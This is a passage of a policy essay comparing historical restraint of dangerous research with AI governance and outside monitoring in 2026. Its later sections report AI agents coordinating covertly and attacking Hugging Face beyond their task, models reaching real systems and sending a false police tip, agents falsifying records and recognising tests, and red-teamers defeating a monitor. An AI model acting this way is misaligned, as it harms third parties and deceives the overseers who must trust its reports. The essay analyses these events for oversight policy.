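But the physicists restricted only publication, keeping their results from Germany while the United States went on to build the bomb. This makes their case a poor precedent for leaving a weapon unbuilt, though a good one for hiding methods from a rival.

### Seven months without certain experiments

By 1974 biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, describes them as excited by the prospect of new drugs and terrified that they might create a disease by accident. That July the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments they considered most dangerous. Time's *DOOMSDAY* lists these as experiments that used animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested,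 but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued binding guidelines for its grant-holders in June 1976. It loosened them over the next few years as the feared diseases did not appear.

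The moratorium was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment. The people who asked for it were giving up their own research, and hardly anyone was yet making money from such research. But Genentech was founded in 1976 to sell products of the new technique, and within two years it had bacteria making human insulin. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* reports that in 2008 Berg doubted whether such a conference could happen again, partly because many scientists by then worked for companies, whereas most of those at Asilomar had worked for public institutions.

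This case supports pacing better than it supports prohibition, because the biologists always meant to continue and used the pause to agree on how.

### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it set up no system of inspections.

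The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in a network called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who also defected, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

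The Biological Weapons Convention has had some success. Most countries have not developed biological weapons, partly because germs are unreliable and can infect the army using them. But the Soviet Union continued its programme for nearly two decades after signing, because a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory and nobody had the right to inspect. Negotiators later drafted rules for inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly to protect its drug companies' trade secrets. AI companies also have trade secrets to protect, which gives them the same reason to oppose inspections.

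### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people, and dozens of countries later banned the practice. Negotiations for a worldwide treaty failed because governments disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have done it, but produced no evidence. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably possible, yet nearly 30 years after Dolly nobody has credibly reported doing so.

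Of these cases, the restraint on human cloning has held the longest. It is evidence against the claim that curiosity can't be stopped, since plenty of biologists must have wondered whether cloning a human would work. But few people wanted the result. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and that failure rate would be unacceptable with human mothers and babies. In their essay for Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil dismiss cloning as a precedent because it offers nobody a quick advantage. They are right that we can learn little from it about how people would treat a technology that did offer one.

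Editing the genes of embryos, so that children inherit the changes, is more tempting and much cheaper. In 2015 scientists at an international summit called it irresponsible to go ahead until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. No other scientist has credibly reported such a birth, though American start-ups have since raised money to study embryo editing.

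A norm among scientists did not stop a determined man with a small team. The norm could survive after he broke it because the harm fell on a few children and others did not have to copy him to keep up. Those who think an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone need a restriction that nobody breaks, but a lone scientist cannot yet pay for the computers needed to build one.

### Bird flu

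Late in 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers describing how they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) recounts the dispute that followed. Some critics feared an accident, and others feared the papers would help someone make a weapon. In December an American advisory board recommended that the journals leave out details of the methods. The World Health Organization then favoured full publication once the security concerns had been dealt with. In March 2012 the board changed its mind, though not unanimously, and the journals went on to publish both papers in full.

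Meanwhile, the researchers had paused their experiments. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues recall announcing a 60-day halt in January 2012. The halt lasted a year. Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* reports that the 40 scientists who had signed it then declared that work should restart wherever governments allowed it.

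In October 2014, the American government paused new funding for gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause after three years and replaced it with case-by-case review. The pause had exceptions, and the agency's director said it had continued to fund some of these experiments, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

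Kawaoka told reporters that his team would now propose experiments it had been unable to do, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. In the same article, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out a weakness in the new review, which required applicants to show that no safer experiment could answer their question. An applicant who asked whether a particular strain could easily become contagious in ferrets would always meet this requirement, because only the dangerous experiment could answer that question with certainty. A company could satisfy a badly written AI rule in the same way by asking whether a more capable AI is possible.

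The policy has since become much stricter. Universities had prepared for new rules due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but an executive order from President Trump superseded them. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed these experiments, reads the policy as forbidding work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other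 specialists think it will leave the country less prepared for pandemics.

According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. The policy covers some of that work indirectly, because universities that receive federal money must report dangerous experiments paid for by others. The government could restrain these virologists largely by withholding grants. It cannot restrain AI companies this way, because they raise their money from investors and customers.

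### Mirror bacteria

Since 2024 biologists have been trying to stop research towards mirror bacteria before anyone can make one. Many molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of life's important sugars are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might not recognise it and viruses might not be able to infect it, so it could spread unchecked and kill people, animals and plants.

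On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to efforts to create mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report (Noema, *The Doomsday Organism*). Several of them had hoped to make such organisms one day (The Straits Times, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*). *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), published by the research institute RAND in November, estimates that scientists might manage it in ten to 30 years.

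Institutions have responded to mirror biology unusually early. Scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General called the risks extraordinarily high in March 2026, and UNESCO's bioethics committee wants a worldwide moratorium. The American policy of July counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have refused to support the work, though Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its list of subjects that could be misused. No binding global ban exists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for regulation.

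The remaining dispute is over which research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules make useful drugs because the body is slow to break them down. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China who makes such molecules, says that a mirror organism is far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. But other biologists are learning to build ordinary cells from scratch, and BBC Science Focus reports that some experts fear what will happen when the two fields are combined. To make a mirror organism, someone would then need only to combine methods that other scientists had developed for good reasons.

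So far everyone seems to have complied, but nobody could make a mirror bacterium anyway. It ought to be one of the easiest dangerous inventions to give up, since the organism itself has hardly any use and many of the people best able to make it don't want it made. If restraint fails with mirror bacteria, it will probably fail with AI.

### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected many cases that are less well known than these. American and Soviet officials abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Edward Teller designed a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments have started or considered, and they gave up most of them.

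Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds because they remember weapons that were built better than weapons that were cancelled. Suppose inventors proposed 100 dangerous technologies, and people built 60 and abandoned 40. Historians who know about all 60 but only 10 of the 40 will think that people built 60 out of 70, or 86 percent, when the true figure is 60 percent.

The opposite error is to assume that every abandoned idea was dropped out of caution. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft because of their cost as well as their danger. Maas admits that the motives are often hard to separate, but he finds a few cases in which treaties, public pressure or fear of the consequences seem to have been decisive. He does not conclude that holding back AI would be easy or wise.

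Katja Grace, an AI researcher who has argued for slowing AI down, adds that restraint doesn't usually need a world government, and that ordinary regulation can be enough to hold back even something valuable. Her examples include vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. This shows that officials can hold up useful research for decades, and that they may do great harm if they are wrong.

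### What made restraint easier

The table gives rough judgements about each case, with superintelligence for comparison.

| Research | Commercial value | Military value | Easy to detect? | Cost of entry | Did scientists agree on restraint? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results | Some | Huge, but uncertain in 1939 | No | Moderate | Most in 1939, nearly all in 1940 | Failed, then worked in wartime |
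| Recombinant DNA | Little at first | Little at first | No | Low | Mostly | Held for seven months |
| Biological weapons | None | Moderate | No | Moderate | Mostly, outside secret programmes | Soviet Union cheated |
| Human cloning | Little | None | Not before a birth | Moderate | Yes | Has held since 1997 |
| Heritable gene editing | Some | Little | Not before a birth | Low | Mostly | One known defector |
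| Contagious bird flu | Little | Some | No | Moderate | No | Paused twice, now barred from US funding |
| Mirror bacteria | Very little | Little | No | High | Mostly | Untested |
| Superintelligence | Enormous | Enormous | Yes, while it needs large data centres | Very high, but falling | No | Undecided |

Whether restraint succeeds seems to depend most on how valuable the technology is. The longest success was in restricting cloning, which few people wanted, and none of these cases combined great commercial value with great military value, as superintelligence does. Maas notes that restraint was easier when a technology took years to develop and produced nothing to sell along the way. AI companies sell each model they make, and the revenue helps pay for the next one.

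The visibility and cost of AI research give more reason to think it could be restricted. An inspector is more likely to notice a data centre that uses as much power as a city than a laboratory the size of a kitchen. Soviet officials could disguise weapons work as vaccine research, but they would have struggled to hide a purchase of 100,000 specialised chips. However, a new algorithm can be sent by email, and as methods improve, AI research will become harder to detect, as biological research already is.

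Agreement among scientists helps to stop dangerous research, especially when they would be giving up their own work, but it did not stop He Jiankui from editing human embryos. AI researchers disagree about the danger. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, while Yann LeCun thinks current methods are nowhere near it.

Nuclear weapons are probably the closest comparison to superintelligence, because both are expensive, hard to hide and of great military value. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all gave up nuclear programmes that might have succeeded, the last two under American pressure. This is evidence against the Mechanize essay's prediction that every attempt to stop a decisive technology will fail. But although restraint has kept the number of nuclear-armed countries low, there are still nine, and a prohibition of superintelligence would fail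 if even one country built it.

There is therefore better historical evidence that dangerous research can be delayed than that it can be stopped permanently. That is enough for people who want a few more years of safety research, but it is weaker support for a ban that might have to last for generations.

### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute cited human cloning, heritable gene editing and gain-of-function research as technologies that society had already paused. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not quickly agree to one, but the laboratories did not pause and governments did not impose a moratorium.

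Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. This was the main difference from Berg's letter of 1974, in which the signatories promised to suspend their own experiments. Most signatories of the 2023 letter were asking other people to stop, and those people had investors to satisfy and no agreed danger as a reason to stop.

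The failure of the letter calling for a pause is weaker evidence than it may seem that such research cannot be stopped. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He had criticised the letter and was not complying with it, but his remark suggests that a short pause would have disrupted his company less than the public argument implied. Nobody tested whether the companies would have obeyed a law requiring a pause.

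### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Governments that do nothing now might find later that they no longer can. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes 15 ways this could happen. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not the Barnett who wrote for Mechanize.) He starts from a treaty like the one his colleagues drafted, which limits the size of training runs, and sorts the dangers into four groups:

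- **Hardware.** Smugglers and ordinary buyers may spread chips so widely that governments cannot find enough of them.
- **Training limits.** Better methods may let people train dangerous models with fewer chips, or with many small sets of chips linked over the internet.
- **Dangerous models.** Someone may train a model that can cause a catastrophe, or one that can help to build such a model.
- **Politics.** Countries may refuse inspections, companies may lobby against restraint, or the public may come to depend on AI.

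Barnett thinks governments could reverse some of the political failures, such as a refusal to allow inspections. But he rates five of the 15 developments as almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms and the creation or release of a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Inspectors could account for the uranium when South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, but no one knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model.

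It is also hard to say how quickly the opportunity will pass. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Suppose governments set a limit at a hundredth of the computing power a dangerous model needs today. Such a model would fit under the limit after about four years at the slow rate, or less than 14 months at the fast rate.

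He finds no clear point of no return, so he advises governments to act early by tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, developing ways to monitor data centres, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. None of these measures would halt AI. Szilard gave similar advice in 1935, when he predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late.

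The advice is sound for minor precautions but less convincing for more burdensome ones, because the same reasoning could justify almost anything at almost any time. Barnett's definition of a dangerous model also suggests there is less time to act than some readers might expect, because it includes models that substantially help to develop a catastrophic successor. METR already attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI doing AI research. If models like these lead to a catastrophic one, governments may already have missed their easiest chance to act.

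### Would China hold back?

Every proposal for a worldwide halt depends on China, and Amodei wrote in January that he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop. The evidence since then is mixed. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it would speed up legislation on AI and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were showing signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion might threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said no outlet this authoritative had used stronger language about the danger.

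These are signs that at least some people close to the leadership take loss of control seriously, which weakens the assumption that China would race regardless of what anyone else did. But safety standards govern how companies build AI and need not limit how capable it becomes. The government also gives up nothing when a party journal publishes an essay, whereas it would give something up by stopping a training run. China's treatment of He Jiankui shows that it can punish a scientist for violating a norm and then write that norm into law. But the state might be less willing to act against a company whose work on superintelligence served its interests than against a scientist who embarrassed it.

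The Soviet biological programme is a reason to distrust promises that nobody can check. It also raises the question of what Chinese officials believe about the United States, since Alibek's colleagues justified their cheating by assuming that the Americans were cheating too. Chinese officials have heard an American president tell the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Barnett points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. Neither government had to decide first whether the other was sincere, because inspectors could count the missiles. A Chinese government that wanted to stop pursuing superintelligence would need as much access to American data centres as the Americans would demand to Chinese ones.

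## Does outside monitoring find and stop dangerous work?

Nuclear inspectors can count missiles, but an inspector at an AI company has to judge what software might do, which its own developers often don't know. The case for open but monitored research depends on monitors being able to see the work, understand it, tell the public about it, and halt it.

Outside evaluators were examining the leading companies before the worst incidents of 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. Four months later, agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face.

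### Who noticed, and how late

On 8 July OpenAI began running hacking tests with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's software would score them, and that they joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

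No outside monitor is known to have noticed the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face's own staff analysed and contained it, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Senator Sanders's office. In the meantime the agents kept going and, by OpenAI's account, also compromised some of the company's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July. There may have been earlier warnings. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but it is unclear when anyone at the company first noticed this.

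Anthropic took even longer to find some of its own incidents. Three Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search found four incidents, all in tests built by that partner.

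In October Anthropic published another report, on unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites. In July one model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. The tip did little harm, but a company that took two months to detect and report it might also miss something more serious.

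Access lets outsiders see things they would otherwise miss. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR could include models the company had not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. That argument fails once the internal models are included. This is good evidence for letting inspectors in, since the speed of progress inside the companies is one of the main things a government would want to know.

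### What the investigators could understand

On 28 July METR published a list of questions that a thorough investigation of an AI incident should answer. Investigators should establish which models took part, what safeguards were active and whether the agents tried to deceive people. They should also look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. The Decoder reports that a full investigation might take weeks or months.

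METR arrived at OpenAI the next day for a planned two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, so two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days there in total. They learned a great deal about what the agents did and why. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the later attack on its infrastructure. METR therefore could not say whether OpenAI had responded well or whether its repairs would work.

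The investigators also had far more material than they could read, with over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced more than a thousand pages. In one case they missed a large amount of data, and in another they reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. METR noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident that it would have caught them.

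At least 7 percent of the records METR reviewed contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the examples it found were small and obvious. METR saw no sign that agents had rewritten records afterwards, but it could not rule this out. An inspector who relies on an AI's own account of its work will have a harder job as AI gets better at hiding what it has done.

This difficulty also affects decision-makers inside companies. Developers often support a release with a system card, which describes a model and its test results, or a safety case, which argues step by step that the model is safe enough to use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that these documents once showed that their writers understood the system, but may no longer do so. Companies write them in a hurry, and AI can now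 produce a convincing one that no person properly understands.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that whoever approves a release should also sign a statement of what they understand about the system, the safety argument and the decision. The signer would also list what they did not understand and whether it mattered. An assessor would test whether the signer could explain the argument, predict what would happen in a new situation and revise their view when challenged. Barrett and colleagues have applied the method to two imagined decisions but have not yet tried the tests on a real decision-maker. The idea is sensible, but a company racing its competitors might treat the statement as a formality.

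Outside reviewers can at least find weak arguments. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the risk. METR's November assessment shows why such surveys need care. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the company's models had been improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). Either the employees were exaggerating, or much of the time they saved did little to improve the models.

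### What the public gets to know

METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out much of the evidence behind its findings because of Anthropic's redactions. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

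Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and that the information was commercially sensitive. His first reason is serious, and anyone who wants to slow AI down should probably accept it. But outsiders can't easily tell how many of the redactions it explains, because the same redactions would also protect Anthropic's profits.

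A government inspector could read the full evidence without publishing it, as bank supervisors do. The public would still have to trust the inspector, but the inspector would answer to elected officials and would not need the company's permission to see the evidence.

METR also compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with the private version. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and thought that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording understated the acceleration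 without being exactly false, and nobody could have known this without seeing both versions.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. The review may have hastened the announcement, although the company had already promised to explain where it stood.

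METR depends on companies to let it in, unlike air accident investigators, who don't need an airline's invitation. It takes no payment for its assessments and lives on donations, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, though it accepts free use of the companies' models, including about $400,000 worth in the OpenAI investigation. The need for an invitation is probably a bigger problem than the free use. In its August report, METR stood by its findings but admitted that worry about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions.

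Companies disclose less to the general public than they do to METR. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had revised their questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came in the middle, so the companies closest to superintelligence were not the most open. The index measures only disclosure, so a high score does not mean that a model is safe.

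### What the law requires

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and the European Union (the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models) have passed laws that require some disclosure.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| What large developers must disclose | A public safety plan, a report with each new frontier model, and summaries for the state of risks from internal use | Much the same public safety plan and reports | Technical details for regulators, and a public summary of the training data |
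| Who receives incident reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
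| Can officials halt a project? | No | No | They can restrict or recall a model on the EU market |

California's reporting deadlines run from when the company discovers an incident, so a company that takes two months to notice something can still report it on time. Many incidents would not need to be reported at all, because SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face might fall in the last category, but the false police tip almost certainly would not. California also keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only an anonymous annual summary, starting in 2027.

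The laws may also miss some of the most important models, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below California's and New York's threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU's stricter duties start at 10^25, but its Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. About 95 percent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

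In September 2025, shortly before SB 53 passed, legislators removed its requirement for outside audits. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* noted that catching a company that broke its own safety promises would then depend almost entirely on whistleblowers. The law does protect employees who report serious dangers. New York's legislature had originally barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed this ban.

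So neither state can stop a company from training a model, and in most cases the EU can act only after the company has put the model on sale. The federal government has other tools, such as export controls, and tests some models itself, but it has refused to release information about how the testing works. In 2026 the companies themselves did most of the stopping. After its July review, Anthropic built software that watches for a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The software blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Against an attack that lasts hours, this is much more useful than a law with a 15-day deadline. But it works only on behaviour that the company has thought to look for, and the company can switch it off.

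### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He had spent three years doing research at the two companies (Huamani, 2026). He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had over 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026).

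Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which called him a whistleblower. This makes it hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value. But he did not expose hidden wrongdoing. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would as the race intensified. He gave the public an insider's judgement, which is useful but hard for outsiders to check.

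Coxon also warned that models had become harder to monitor and now routinely recognised when someone was testing them. If a model behaves better during a test than at other times, an inspector who only runs tests will think it is safer than it is.

Forlini complained that the researcher did not explain what people should do about the danger. That is a little unfair, because according to The Tribune's *AI researcher claims labs making 'superhuman' without enough safeguards*, he called for governments and laboratories to agree on safeguards and suggested that they might have to stop improving models for a time. He did not want single companies to stop while others continued.

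His resignation drew public attention, but it is difficult to find anything else that changed because of it. Anthropic's head of alignment research echoed his concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution for aligning such powerful AI, according to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Amodei published his call for pacing four days later but gave other reasons for it, and the British and American bills to ban superintelligence were already under way. Other insiders were also becoming uneasy. *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), from Slashdot, reports that hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

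A regulator would be unwise to rely on resignations. People who leave lose their access, so they can't report what happens next, and those with valuable shares have a strong reason to stay quiet.

### Evaluators who stay

Amodei's pacing plan proposes giving evaluators permanent, employee-level access, which would avoid some of these problems. METR's researchers began such work at Anthropic in October, and OpenAI has announced that it will also bring in outside assessors. McCandlish said that METR's November assessment was a separate project, so it cannot show how well the new arrangement works.

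The main advantage of having evaluators work inside a company would be that they could learn about problems sooner. A team that arrives after an incident has to reconstruct what happened from records the company has found for it. Evaluators who worked at OpenAI in May and June might have heard about the unauthorised message boards over lunch and asked what else the models were doing. They could also compare a company's public statements with its private ones before publication, when a misleading figure would still be easy to correct.

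Outsiders can also look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 that outside monitoring can prevent harm, because a company can fix a fault that a friendly tester has found. Yet METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March, and the company still failed to notice the incidents that began in April. METR had tested only part of Anthropic's monitoring, and outside testers can't check everything in three weeks.

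Permanent access also has drawbacks. Evaluators would know secrets that rivals and foreign governments want. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. Evaluators who share an office with the staff for years may also become reluctant to embarrass them. And an invited evaluator has no power to stop a project, though a law requiring such access could also let evaluators report directly to an official who can halt work.

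### Whether the known incidents are reassuring

An optimist can point out that we know about all these incidents. OpenAI let investigators in during its own inquiry, gave them unredacted records and twice invited them back to see more. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records and published what it found, including some embarrassing details. Nobody died, and both companies changed how they work. Aviation became safe in much the same way, because people investigated accidents and learned from them.

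A pessimist can reply that in each case the scrutiny came after the AI had acted. METR reached OpenAI 18 days after the attack on Hugging Face began and published its findings about four weeks after that. That would be quick for a plane crash investigation, but it would be little use against agents able to take over the internet, which Amodei fears may come soon. Investigations after the fact offer even less reassurance to people who think an uncontrolled superintelligence could not be stopped.

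Both are right about the incidents of 2026, which were small enough to learn from. They disagree about whether a much larger one will happen before people learn those lessons. The list of known incidents can't settle this, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed.

Permanent evaluators could help estimate that number. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a company finds 20 incidents in a year and evaluators, searching separately, find ten, including five the company had already found. The company found half of the evaluators' incidents, so it probably finds about half of all incidents, which would make the total about 40. Together they found 25, so about 15 remain undiscovered. If the company had already found nine of the evaluators' ten, the total would be about 22, and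 about one would be missing.

The estimate would be too low if some incidents were hard for anyone to find, for example because an AI had deliberately hidden them. The method also works only if the evaluators decide for themselves where to look. In August METR could ask OpenAI for more records, but it had to rely on the company to search for them.

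## Does freedom of inquiry cover this research, and who should decide?

An inspector who halted a training run would be stopping research. Many people think governments should almost never do that, because free inquiry has brought great benefits and censors have often been wrong. Whether this principle protects frontier AI research depends on why inquiry deserves protection.

### Mill's poisons and Polanyi's jigsaw

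John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of free discussion in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who suppress an opinion assume they cannot be wrong about it. The opinion may be true or partly true, and even a false one is useful, because people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the reasons for them. This argument applies well to the debate about superintelligence, where a government that silenced either those who expect a catastrophe or those who expect cures would make it harder to learn who is right.

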